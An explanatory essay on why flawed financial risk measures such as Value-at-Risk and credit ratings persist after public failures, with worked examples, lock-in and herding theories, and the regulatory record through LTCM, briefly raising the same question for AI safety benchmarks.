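# Why discredited risk measures stay in use after public failures, and whether AI safety benchmarks will too

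## What these measures are, and what it means for one to fail and survive

A risk measure is a number or grade that summarizes how much an investment, or a whole bank, might lose. Two of them have shaped finance since the 1990s. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Critics faulted VaR after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, and both VaR and ratings after the financial crisis of 2008. Banks, funds and regulators still use both. AI companies now report the safety of their systems using standard tests called benchmarks, which may prove just as hard to drop.

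### Trading portfolios and capital

A bank divides what it owns into two "books". The banking book holds mostly loans that the bank plans to keep until the borrowers repay. The trading book holds assets that the bank plans to buy and sell, including shares, bonds, currencies, and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The prices of these assets change daily, so a trading portfolio gains or loses money even if the bank makes no trades.

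Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to pay back, mainly its shareholders' money and past profits. A bank that owns $100 of assets and has borrowed $92 can lose up to $8 and still repay its lenders. Shareholders usually prefer less capital, because the same profit then gives them a higher return on each dollar they put in. Depositors might object, but deposit insurance removes their reason to care, as Holton (2002) explains in *History of Value-at-Risk*. The insurance stops panics in which everyone withdraws at once, but it also means that depositors don't check a bank's health before handing over money. Regulators check instead, and they set a minimum amount of capital.

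That minimum depends on risk. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, sets standards that countries write into their own rules. It requires a bank to hold capital of at least 8% of its "risk-weighted assets", a total in which riskier holdings count for more. A lower risk number therefore saves the bank money, even if the bank is no safer.

### Value-at-Risk

A one-day 99% VaR of $5m means that the bank expects the portfolio to lose more than $5m on only one trading day in a hundred. Formally, if F(x) is the probability that the loss is at most x, the VaR at level α is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least α.

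Suppose a portfolio's daily results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1m. In a normal distribution, 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the 99% VaR is $2.33m.

Real portfolios do not come with a distribution attached, and somebody has to supply one. Linsmeier and Pearson (1996), in *Risk Measurement*, set out three ways of doing it. The variance-covariance method estimates from past data how much each price varies and how the prices move together, assumes a bell curve, and reads off the VaR as above. Historical simulation takes the price changes of, say, the last 500 days, works out what today's portfolio would have made or lost on each of them, and ranks the results; the 99% VaR is then roughly the fifth-worst. In Monte Carlo simulation a computer draws thousands of random price changes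 from an assumed distribution and ranks those. Each method leans on the past, and a quiet past produces a small VaR. (Stressed VaR, which the Basel Committee added in 2009, is the same calculation on data from a period of severe losses.)

VaR is thus a definition, and the number a bank reports also depends on its internal model, data and software. Holton recounts a 1997 test in which Marshall and Siegel gave software vendors the same portfolios, data and method. For interest rate swaps, the standard deviation of the vendors' results was 21% of the median.

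The Basel Committee's 1996 rules based a capital requirement on ten-day 99% VaR. A bank had to hold either the previous day's figure or three times the average over the previous sixty trading days, whichever was larger. The multiplier of three is a cushion against errors in the model, and supervisors raised it for banks whose losses exceeded their VaR too often. If each day's result is independent of the last, the ten-day VaR of the example portfolio is $2.33m times the square root of ten, about $7.4m. Three times that is about $22m, and dividing by 8% gives the $275m that the portfolio adds to the bank's risk-weighted assets.

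Market risk made up only 4.0% of risk-weighted assets at large international banks at the end of 2017, according to the Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019).

### Expected shortfall

The 99% VaR marks the point where the worst 1% of days begins, but it doesn't measure how bad those days get. A trader who sells insurance against a rare crash collects a small premium on most days and takes an enormous loss on a few. If the crash has less than a 1% chance of happening, it doesn't affect the 99% VaR. The Basel Committee concedes in its note that this gave banks a perverse incentive to hold such positions.

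Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over a stated share of the worst days. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014) gives the formula: ES at level α is 1/(1 − α) times the integral of VaR from α to 1, which is the average of every VaR from that level upward. For the example portfolio, the 97.5% expected shortfall is $2.34m, within 1% of the 99% VaR of $2.33m. The Committee chose the 97.5% level with that rough equivalence in mind, so a bank whose results follow a bell curve would notice almost no change.

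Market returns have fatter tails than a normal distribution. They are often modeled instead using a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which looks similar in the middle but produces extreme days far more often.

| | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation $1m | $2.33m | $2.34m |
| Student t (4 degrees of freedom), in multiples of its scale | 3.75 | 3.99 |
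| The same Student t, rescaled to a standard deviation of $1m | $2.65m | $2.82m |

Expected shortfall now exceeds VaR by about 7%. The bigger jump in the table, from $2.33m to $2.65m, comes from allowing for fat tails while still using VaR. A bank that assumes a bell curve will understate its risk with either measure.

The gap is small in market data as well. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026) reports the ratio of 97.5% expected shortfall to 99% VaR for twelve series of market data and a set of stock portfolios. The ratio can drop below one because the two levels differ. On average it was above 0.9, the floor the European Central Bank uses to check banks' models, but the lowest results were below it.

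Expected shortfall also has critics. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* points out that VaR and expected shortfall are both very hard to estimate so far out in the tail, where there are few past days of data. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) proposes using the median of the worst losses instead of their average. For any smooth distribution, the median of the worst 2% of losses is the 99% VaR, so VaR does contain some information about the tail, but not how far it extends.

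### Two bonds

Another defect of VaR is that the figure for a portfolio can exceed the sum of the figures for its parts. For example, two bonds might each have a 0.9% chance of defaulting and losing their owner $100, with the defaults independent. Each bond's 99% VaR is zero, because its chance of a loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one of them defaults is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%. That is above 1%, so the 99% VaR of the pair is $100.

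An investor who puts $200 in a single one of these bonds has a 0.9% chance of losing everything, compared with about 0.008% for an investor who splits it between two. Yet VaR is zero for the concentrated position and $100 for the spread one, so it ranks them the wrong way round. The 99% expected shortfall is $180 for the concentrated position and about $101 for the spread one.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) made this the basis of a general test. Under this test, a sound measure should be subadditive, meaning that the risk of two positions together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Expected shortfall meets this condition, but VaR does not. David Heath, a co-author, said in a talk of the same title that using VaR can discourage diversification.

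*Subadditivity Re–Examined* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005) gives a similar example, in which splitting money evenly between two assets of the same kind, instead of holding just one, raises the 1% VaR from 3.1 to 4.9. The paper then proves that for assets with ordinary fat tails the problem disappears far enough out in the tail, and its simulations gave the same result. The exceptions are assets that barely move and then jump, such as a currency with a fixed exchange rate, or a bond that pays steadily until it defaults. This is a good defence of VaR for a portfolio of shares, but a weaker one for a portfolio of mortgage securities, the kind that did so much damage in 2008, because those behave much more like such a bond.

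### Credit ratings

Three firms, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issue most of the world's credit ratings. S&P and Fitch grade from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to D, for default, and Moody's uses a nearly identical scale. Grades of BBB− and above count as "investment grade". A company that wants to sell bonds hires and pays an agency to rate them. Until about 1970, investors paid instead, by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Critics of the present arrangement object that a strict agency can lose customers to a lenient one. Agencies reply that they depend on their reputation, and that nobody would pay for grades that investors no longer believed.

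The agencies describe a rating as an opinion about relative risk, but investors treated AAA as close to a guarantee, partly because fewer than one in a hundred AAA companies had defaulted within ten years. They extended that confidence to mortgage securities, which worked differently. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the pool in slices, with the lowest slice taking the first losses. The top slice lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted together, so it could be rated AAA even when the loans were poor. The rating's accuracy therefore depended on the model's estimate of how likely mass default was, and a long period of rising house prices had provided little evidence about that.

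The Basel Committee's 2004 rules tied banks' capital requirements to credit ratings. A bank using the standard method counted a company's bond at 20% of its value if the rating was AA− or better, 50% for the A grades, and 100% from BBB+ down to BB−. It had to hold capital of at least 8% of the counted value, so $100m of AAA bonds required $1.6m and $100m of BBB bonds required $8m. A one-notch downgrade from AA− to A+ multiplied the requirement by 2.5.

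### AI safety benchmarks

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, meant to show how safely an AI model behaves. A developer might give a model 500 harmful requests, count the refusals, and publish the percentage. Like a VaR figure or a rating, the percentage gives outsiders a single result to compare with a competitor's, and it covers only the dangers that the designers thought to include.

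### What failed in 1987

Very few people were using VaR when the stock market crashed on October 19, 1987, so the crash was not a failure of VaR, though histories of risk measurement often begin there. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had adopted a crude forerunner in 1980, setting capital charges to cover thirty days' losses with 95% confidence, but JP Morgan built its firm-wide VaR system only in the late 1980s.

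In the 1987 crash, a set of assumptions from option pricing failed, along with a trading strategy that relied on them. An option is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price in the future. The Black–Scholes model, published in 1973, gives an option's value on the assumption that trading costs nothing and that price changes are independent of one another and follow a form of the bell curve, which makes huge moves very rare. MacKenzie and Bamford explain in *Counterperformativity* that, under these assumptions, a trader can reproduce an option exactly by continually adjusting a holding of shares and cash. Portfolio insurance applied this idea for pension funds and other large investors. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, describes how computer models recommended sales as prices fell, to cap the investors' losses. In the crash, many of these investors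 had to sell into the same falling market, and their selling helped cause the kind of move that was nearly impossible under the model's assumptions.

VaR spread afterwards. In a 1993 survey cited by Holton, 30% of 80 derivatives dealers were using it to support their risk limits. JP Morgan released its method for free as RiskMetrics in October 1994, during a run of embarrassing corporate losses on derivatives. Linsmeier and Pearson still called VaR a "new tool" in July 1996, and that year the Basel Committee accepted it for calculating bank capital requirements. VaR has since stayed in use through two public failures, in 1998 and 2008.

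### Discredited, surviving, entrenched

Losses should exceed a correct 99% daily VaR on two or three days a year. Such a day is called an exception, and it is not in itself a failure of the measure. Even a loss of ten times the VaR is compatible with a correct figure, because VaR is not an upper limit on losses. In this report, a measure is discredited when a public failure shows that it understated the danger people were using it to judge. If regulators take a bank's VaR as evidence that the bank can withstand a crisis, and it then cannot, VaR is discredited for that purpose.

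A risk measure that fails at one purpose may still be good for another. In *What are risk models good for?*, Danielsson imagines three traders who deal in the same things. If one trader's VaR shoots up relative to the others', the manager knows to investigate, even if the cause turns out to be the model. But Danielsson, who was lead author on the 2005 defence of VaR, thinks that for extreme events and the safety of the financial system, such models have little or nothing to offer and can do harm.

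Survival means continued use after such a failure, for whatever reason, and there are three places to look for it.

A measure can survive in law. The Basel Committee's revised standards base modelled capital for trading on expected shortfall, according to their chapter on the internal models approach, but they still use VaR. *The VAR-centric models that never were*, a commentary on the trade site Risk.net, notes that the multiplier that converts expected shortfall into capital depends on how often losses exceed the 99% VaR. Under the older rules, VaR itself accounted for only 19.9% of modelled market-risk requirements at the median bank in a European and US sample at the end of 2024, with stressed VaR and other additions making up most of the rest. The revised standard method still uses ratings to set the charge for default.

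Contracts can also depend on ratings. A pension fund's agreement with its investment manager may limit the manager to bonds rated BBB− or better, and a loan agreement may require a borrower to post collateral if its rating drops. These clauses bind whether or not regulators approve of ratings, until both sides agree to change them.

A measure can also survive through daily use. From 1990, JP Morgan's treasury meeting received a report at 4:15 each afternoon that showed VaR beside the day's profits and losses. The report then went to the chairman. Black–Scholes also survived through daily use. Traders who knew its assumptions were false ran the formula backwards to calculate the volatility implied by an option's market price, then used that figure to compare options.

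A surviving measure is entrenched if its users keep it because replacing it would be too burdensome, not because it works well. One test is whether someone with no old systems or contracts to rewrite would choose it. Daníelsson and colleagues observed that VaR is much easier to put into operation than most alternatives. Keeping VaR for that reason is not entrenchment, because a newcomer would have the same reason to choose it.

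A regulator may keep an old measure because it thinks the replacement is worse, not out of inertia. In the early 1990s the SEC declined to replace its own crude capital rule with a more refined international one. Its analysis had found that the new rule might cut the requirements of US securities firms by 70% or more, which the SEC thought would leave them with too little capital. Counting who still uses a measure will not distinguish this kind of decision from inertia. Better evidence of inertia comes from users who distrust the measure but keep it anyway, or who go on using it after the rule that required it has gone.

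## Theories of why a flawed measure stays in use

People may keep using a measure they distrust for several reasons, and the reason determines what would make them stop. Economists and sociologists have proposed explanations that all seem to fit VaR and credit ratings, but the explanations imply different outcomes when a rule changes, other firms switch, or a better measure appears.

### The measure may be good enough

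The simplest explanation is that the measure works well enough, or that the alternatives are worse. A bank that keeps VaR because it is easy to run may be making a sound choice, even if VaR performed badly in 2008.

If firms keep a flawed measure because it is still useful, new firms would choose it too, and experienced users would defend it in private and rely on it only for the jobs it does well. Firms would switch one by one when something clearly better and equally cheap appeared, because none of them would need to wait for the others.

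### Increasing returns to adoption

Some things become more useful as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. In an example from *Path Dependence*, a railway benefits more from a track gauge when more connecting railways use it.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may pick either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it. A chance lead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, grows until everyone drives on the same side, which may not be the better one. A small payment to individual drivers wouldn't reverse the result, because anyone who switched alone would face oncoming traffic.

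*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* has two technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A buyer's payoff is a fixed liking for the technology plus a bonus for each earlier buyer who chose it. Suppose B's fans like B 10 points more than A, A's fans like A 10 points more than B, and each earlier buyer adds one point. Once A is 11 buyers ahead, B's fans choose A too, and so does every later buyer. In general, A wins for good when its lead exceeds the B fans' extra liking for B divided by the bonus per earlier buyer. Until one side reaches its threshold, the lead moves up or down by one at random. In this example, the market locks in after 121 buyers on average, and an early lead of five buyers raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 73%.

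The best-known historical case is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival layouts multiplied during the typewriter boom that followed. Late in the decade came touch typing, which its inventors had adapted to QWERTY from the start. David names three conditions that locked the layout in:

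- Typists' skills and employers' machines had to match.
- Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and each new machine made QWERTY training more attractive to typists.
- Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

David also cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Private employers had little reason to copy the Navy, because a retrained typist could take the new skill to another firm. A bank's software, staff training and risk limits could keep a flawed risk measure in use, as touch typing did for QWERTY.

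The QWERTY keyboard became the standard example of lock-in, as Lewin notes in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001), but the example is disputed. In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis say the past obviously influences the present, but that the claim that it traps people in bad choices is much stronger and needs its own evidence. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that David's article spread misconceptions about the keyboard. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in in a 2009 laboratory experiment and found no case in which people stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

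That experiment is weak evidence about banks because a few people in a laboratory can switch together much more easily than hundreds of firms whose contracts and regulations specify the old measure. But Liebowitz and Margolis's objection still applies fully, so anyone who says that VaR is locked in must also show that a better measure was available.

### Why comparison matters for a risk measure

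Banks don't have to use the same risk measure, but sharing one lets them compare and discuss results. *Building a Boundary Object* (Millo and Mackenzie, 2007) uses documents and interviews to trace how risk systems based on the Black–Scholes model spread through the Chicago options market. Traders worried about price moves, the securities regulator about losses to brokers' customers, and the clearinghouse, which guarantees trades, about traders who could not pay. All of them could work from the same system's numbers.

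Millo and MacKenzie attribute the success of these systems mainly to their use in communication and organization, and less to their accuracy. They also conclude that accuracy mattered less as agreement on the systems grew. This goes further than Arthur's model, in which a buyer's own preference for a technology counts just as much no matter how many others have adopted it.

### A worked example

Suppose each firm's benefit from a risk measure is its accuracy plus 4 times the share of other firms that use the same one. The old measure has an accuracy of 1 and the new one has 3. If everyone uses the old measure, a firm that stays gets 1 + 4 = 5, and a firm that switches alone gets 3 + 0 = 3. If everyone switched, each firm would be better off, with 3 + 4 = 7, but none gains by switching alone.

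If x is the share of other firms on the new measure, a firm gets 1 + 4(1 − x) by staying with the old measure and 3 + 4x by switching. Switching is better when x is above 25%. A rule that is worth 3 to users of the old measure, for example by lowering their capital requirements, raises the value of staying to 4 + 4(1 − x) and the threshold to 62.5%.

| Share of other firms on the new measure | Benefit of the old measure | Benefit of the old measure with the rule | Benefit of the new measure |
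|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 62.5% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Repealing the rule brings the threshold back down to 25%. But if nobody has switched yet, a firm would still get 5 from staying and 3 from leaving, so it stays. So if increasing returns keep a measure in use, repealing a rule that favors it should change little until something leads more than a quarter of firms to switch together.

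A public failure may not be enough either. If a crisis cut the old measure's accuracy from 1 to 0, a firm would still get 4 by staying and 3 by switching alone. The threshold would fall from 25% to 12.5%, but no firm would switch first. A firm switches alone only if the new measure's advantage in accuracy is larger than the comparison value, which is 4 here. If Millo and MacKenzie are right that users care less about accuracy once a measure is common, change becomes even harder. Halving the weight that firms give to accuracy would raise the original 25% threshold to 37.5%.

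Differences among real firms complicate the prediction. A firm whose comparison value is below 2 would drop the measure on its own as soon as the rule was repealed. If more than a quarter of firms are like this, the rest follow. Lock-in is therefore compatible with a few firms dropping the measure soon after a repeal, as long as most firms keep it.

A firm could also run both measures, using the new one for its own decisions and the old one to talk to everyone else. It would then get 3 + 4 = 7, minus the cost of the second system, which beats staying if that cost is below 2. The same computer simulation can produce both VaR and expected shortfall, so the cost should be small. Lock-in can therefore explain why banks still report VaR, but it is a weaker explanation of why a bank would rely on VaR alone.

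### Rules that create demand, and numbers that pay

Rules alone could also explain why a flawed measure stays in use. Critics of the rating agencies argue that investors want ratings largely because regulations reward their use. If rules create the demand, use should fall soon after the rules are repealed, rise and fall with the size of the reward, and be rare where no rule applies.

However, rules often follow practice. Some derivatives dealers were already using VaR before the Basel Committee accepted it for capital requirements. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a sociology paper, describes how powerful organizations try to get their own procedures written into law and public standards, so that competitors have to follow them. If a measure spread before any rule required it, its users had another reason to adopt it, and that reason may outlast the rule.

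A firm can also keep a flawed measure because it profits from using it. Under the 1996 Basel rules, a portfolio whose daily profit and loss had a standard deviation of $1m needed about $22m of capital. If a more accurate measure raised that by 20%, the bank would need another $4.4m. If shareholders expected 10% a year and lenders charged 4%, raising that money as equity instead of debt would cost an extra $264,000 a year. A trader whose bonus depends on staying within a VaR limit has a similar reason to prefer a measure that misses rare losses, even without regulation.

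This explanation and increasing returns lead to opposite predictions about a joint switch. Firms held back only by comparison value would welcome one, because each would rise from 5 to 7. Firms that profit from a low number would lobby against it. They should also be quick to drop a measure that makes them look riskier than they are.

### Shared blame

Being wrong along with everyone else can do less harm to a career than being wrong alone. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents a model in which managers who worry about their reputations "simply mimic the investment decisions of other managers", even when their own information points the other way. This is rational for the managers, though wasteful for society.

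To apply the idea to risk measures, imagine two banks whose chief risk officers must each decide whether to go on relying on VaR. Half of all risk officers are skilled, and none of them knows whether he or she is. Skilled officers read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, and unskilled ones 50%. Two skilled officers always reach the same reading, because they notice the same things and are misled by the same things. Later everyone learns whether VaR was adequate, and employers reconsider how likely each officer is to be skilled. If employers assume that officers acted on their own evidence, the second officer ends up with one of these reputations:

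| | Both officers made the same choice | The officers chose differently |
|---|---|---|
| The second officer was right | 66% | 60% |
| The second officer was wrong | 33% | 7% |

Suppose the first officer keeps VaR and the second has evidence against it. If VaR initially had an even chance of being adequate, the two officers' evidence cancels out, leaving the chance even. Dropping VaR gives the second officer an expected reputation of about 33%, the average of 60% and 7%, while keeping it gives about 50%. So the second officer keeps VaR, and employers who understand this learn nothing from the choice.

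Scharfstein and Stein thought that the effect required skilled managers to make the same mistakes. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that this holds only in a special case. Suppose instead that the officers' errors are independent and that VaR had a 60% chance of being adequate from the start. The second officer expects a reputation of 45% from keeping VaR and 36% from dropping it. In this case, being wrong together hurts a reputation as much as being wrong alone. The officer copies because VaR will probably turn out to be adequate, and employers reward being right.

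The officer's choice can still be bad for the bank. If the bank gains $1m by relying on an adequate VaR and loses $2m by relying on an inadequate one, the choice loses it $0.2m on average.

Copying can happen without concern for reputation. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say that people herd if they would have invested on their own but hold back after learning that others decided not to. They may believe that the others know something they don't. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe how, after enough earlier decisions, the next person's own information is too weak to outweigh them, and everyone copies. Investors may also act alike without copying, because they have similar information.

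A public failure helps to distinguish these cases. It should lead firms that copied the measure out of trust to reconsider, but firms that copied it for protection remain protected as long as the others keep using it.

*Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* presents a model in which managers put off closing bad projects because closing one would damage their reputations. When a shock forces some projects across the industry to close, managers with other bad projects close them too, because the shock hides the real reason for closing them. If shared blame keeps flawed risk measures in use, we should expect firms to abandon them at about the same time, during or soon after an industry-wide crisis.

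### Showing diligence

Meyer and Rowan suggested that organizations adopt some techniques because outsiders expect them, whether or not the techniques work. Using such a technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". One of their examples is economic forecasting inside companies. Even if nobody reads or believes the forecasts, they make a plan look sound to investors. If the plan fails, its managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

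In an organization that works this way, the formal procedures tend to stop matching the actual work. Meyer and Rowan mention No Smoking signs, which a company needs to avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces them. They expected this mismatch to be common where results are hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to prove that a school taught its graduates badly. A 99% VaR is also hard to judge, because it has only two or three exceptions in a normal year.

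Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, extended the argument to risk management. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) separates primary risk, such as the danger that a company's accounts are wrong, from secondary risk, such as the danger that the auditor gets the blame. Power argues that professionals increasingly manage secondary risk. University teachers, for instance, write blander references for their students, and employers have learned to ignore them. As in the adoption example, each professional is behaving sensibly and none gains by changing alone. Power doubts that reforming liability law would make much difference, because defensive habits have become part of how organizations operate.

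Power's essay *The risk management of nothing*, written after the financial crisis, blames a "logic of the audit trail" for risk systems that gave banks limited or even illusory security. A passage reproduced in Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012) compares the paperwork to "a defence against anxiety". Staff who complete it feel they have dealt with the risk and have little time left to imagine what else could go wrong.

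Power supports the argument with examples but does not measure how common the behavior is. The popularity of a measure is not evidence for the argument either. Boxenbaum writes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers who followed Meyer and Rowan confused cause and effect, treating similarity between organizations as the reason practices spread. A measure that appeared in every board report but affected no decision would be stronger evidence.

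Looking diligent and sharing blame both protect people from criticism, but they depend on different audiences. If a court or an auditor accepted a substitute for VaR, a firm that wanted to look diligent could switch at once, but a risk officer who feared being wrong alone would wait for other banks to switch.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Firms that profit from a low risk estimate may lobby for a rule that rewards using the measure, and the rule then leads other firms to adopt it. By the time regulators repeal the rule, auditors expect firms to use the measure, and everyone can use it to compare results.

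Comparison value and shared blame are especially hard to tell apart, since both make a measure more attractive as more firms use it. Suppose that in the worked example, fear of blame adds to a measure's value 2 times the share of other firms using it. The threshold rises from 25% to one third, exactly as it would if comparison value were 6 instead of 4, so we can't distinguish the two by counting users. A better test would look at funds whose managers invest only their own money. These managers have no employer to blame them, but they still need to compare their results with other people's.

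If a measure stays in use after the rule requiring it is repealed, that is evidence that rules are not the only reason for its use. But it is consistent with most of the other explanations, including the possibility that the measure is good enough. Some modellers have told interviewers that they distrust their own models, which is hard to reconcile with the measure being good enough.

| Explanation | If regulators repeal a rule that rewards the measure | If many firms move to a better measure together | Other evidence to expect |
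|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Little change | No rush to follow; each firm judges for itself | New firms choose it, and users defend it in private |
| Increasing returns | Little change until enough firms move together | The rest follow willingly | Firms report the old measure and may use a better one internally |
| Rules create demand | Use falls soon afterwards | Firms follow only if the new measure earns the same reward | Little use where no rule applies |
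| Private profit | Use falls only where the profit came from the rule | Firms resist if the new number is higher | Firms drop measures that overstate their risk |
| Shared blame | Little change | The rest follow | Private doubts; firms abandon the measure in bunches around a crisis |
| Showing diligence | Little change until courts and auditors accept a substitute | Firms follow once outsiders expect the new measure, and may keep both | The number appears in reports but does not affect decisions |

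## The official record: how VaR came through 1987, 1998 and 2008

After each of these crises, officials held inquiries and rewrote some rules. Their reports and rulebooks show that VaR spread after 1987 and kept spreading after 1998. After 2008, regulators gave it a much smaller role in capital requirements but did not remove it.

### After the 1987 crash

On October 19, 1987, the S&P 500 index of US shares fell 20.5%, having already fallen about 9% the week before. President Reagan appointed a task force under the banker Nicholas Brady, which reported in January 1988. Its recommendations for the exchanges included a single agency to coordinate regulation across the stock and futures markets, consistent margin rules, linked clearing systems and trading halts. Bank rules hardly changed. The Basel Committee's first capital accord, published that July, required banks to hold capital against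 credit risk, the danger that borrowers fail to repay, but not against falls in market prices.

VaR would have given little warning of the 1987 crash. Suppose a bank held $100m of shares whose daily price changes had a standard deviation of 1%. Its one-day 99% VaR would have been $2.33m. The 20.5% fall on October 19 would have lost it $20.5m, nearly nine times as much. The capital rule that the Committee adopted in 1996 would have required about $22m, barely enough to cover that day's loss. Over the six trading days from the close on October 9 to the close on October 19, the bank would have lost about $28m.

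After the 1987 crash, large investors gave up portfolio insurance, option traders stopped assuming that returns followed a bell curve, and banks began stress-testing their current portfolios against the price moves of October 1987. The crash's link to VaR is weaker than the usual story implies. Philippe Jorion's textbook *Value at Risk* credits the term to Till Guldimann, head of global research at JP Morgan in the late 1980s. By Jorion's account, the bank's managers were debating what it meant to be fully hedged. A bank could hold long-term bonds, which gave steady income but fluctuated in price, or cash, which held its price but gave unsteady income. The managers decided that value mattered more than income, so they needed a way to measure changes in value.

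### RiskMetrics and the 1996 amendment

VaR's first influential endorsement came from the industry. In July 1993 the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers and officials, published *Derivatives: Practices and Principles*, which advised dealers to measure market risk every day and named VaR the best way to do it. Dennis Weatherstone, the JP Morgan chairman who received the 4:15 report each afternoon, chaired the study.

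RiskMetrics, which JP Morgan released the next year, gave other firms the data and formulas to follow that advice. It set daily VaR at 1.65 standard deviations, the 95% level for a bell curve. It updated the variance (the square of the standard deviation) each day by multiplying the previous day's variance by 0.94 and adding 0.06 times the square of the latest price change.

If a portfolio's standard deviation was $1m, its VaR was $1.65m. After a $5m loss, the new variance was 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, so the standard deviation rose to $1.56m and VaR to $2.58m. A trader with a VaR limit of $2m could go from inside the limit to well over it overnight without having traded. Getting back under it meant selling the day after the loss, probably at the same time as everyone else with a similar limit.

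Meanwhile, the Basel Committee proposed a charge for market risk in April 1993, using a fixed formula for every bank. Banks objected that the formula ignored much of the benefit of diversification, gave them no reason to improve their own systems, and would force them to run a second set of calculations for the regulator. In April 1995 the Committee proposed letting banks use their own VaR models instead, and the amendment of January 1996 made that official. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to run stress tests alongside it.

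The Committee required 99% confidence, a ten-day horizon and at least a year of data. If a bank gave recent days more weight, the average age of its data had to be at least six months. Under the RiskMetrics weighting the average age is about 17 trading days, so RiskMetrics, the best-known VaR method, did not qualify. The longer window made capital requirements steadier, but it also meant that one calm year was enough to produce a low requirement.

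The Committee also published an overview explaining why the amendment multiplied VaR by at least three. Market price changes have fatter tails than a normal distribution. Volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, so the past may be a poor guide to the future. Models use end-of-day positions, which leave out trading within the day. They also simplify complex instruments such as options and cannot capture exceptional events. The overview contained most of the arguments that critics would make against VaR in 2008, twelve years later.

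So the Committee knew about the defects and judged that a multiplier would make up for them. But a multiplier doesn't help when a position's VaR is close to zero, because three times that VaR is still close to zero.

### Long-Term Capital Management

John Meriwether, a former Salomon Brothers trader, started the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, two founders of option pricing theory. The fund looked for pairs of similar securities with slightly different prices, bought the cheaper one, sold the more expensive one, and waited for the gap to close. The profit on each trade was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.8bn of capital and $125bn of assets, plus derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion.

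The partners of Long-Term Capital Management decided how much to borrow by measuring volatility, much as a bank does with VaR. Jorion, in *Risk Management Lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, puts the fund's estimate of its daily standard deviation at about $45m. That implies a standard deviation of $206m over a month of 21 trading days, and a 99% monthly VaR of about $480m. In August 1998, after Russia defaulted on its domestic debt, the fund lost about $1.7bn. That is more than eight monthly standard deviations, a loss that would not be expected even once in the life of the universe if returns followed a normal distribution.

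The error came partly from correlations. Suppose a fund has 25 trades, each with a daily standard deviation of $9m. If the trades are independent, the fund's daily standard deviation is $9m times the square root of 25, or $45m. If the correlation between every pair rises to 0.3, it becomes about $129m, even though the fund's positions are the same. LTCM had trades in many countries, and in calm years their results were only loosely related. After Russia's default, investors everywhere wanted the safer and more easily sold security in each pair, so the price gaps widened in all the markets at once. By late September the fund had lost more than 90% of its capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's main creditors together, and fourteen of them put in about $3.6bn for 90% of the fund.

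The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the US Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the futures regulator, reported in April 1999. It concluded that LTCM and its lenders had underestimated how likely price gaps were to widen in many markets at once. Its main concern was borrowing. It recommended that banks check their hedge fund clients more carefully, that public companies disclose their large exposures to heavily indebted funds, and that Congress clarify how derivatives are settled in bankruptcy.

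The Group also wanted large hedge funds to publish more about themselves, including a comprehensive measure of market risk such as VaR. Officials thus responded to a fund that had misjudged its risk by asking for more VaR figures, this time in public. Congress did not pass the disclosure bill that followed. The Working Group did not propose to withdraw VaR from bank capital rules, and the Basel Committee left the 1996 formula in place.

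Officials who blamed LTCM's lenders could reasonably conclude that the remedy was better information. LTCM was not a bank, so the 1996 rules did not apply to it. Its leverage of about 25 to 1 would have worried a careful lender even without VaR, and most of its lenders had not asked for full information. But banks held many of the same trades and measured their risk in the same way. The economist Avinash Persaud argued in a 2000 essay that VaR limits had made matters worse, because rising volatility pushed many banks over their limits together and they all sold. His argument did not lead to a change in the rules.

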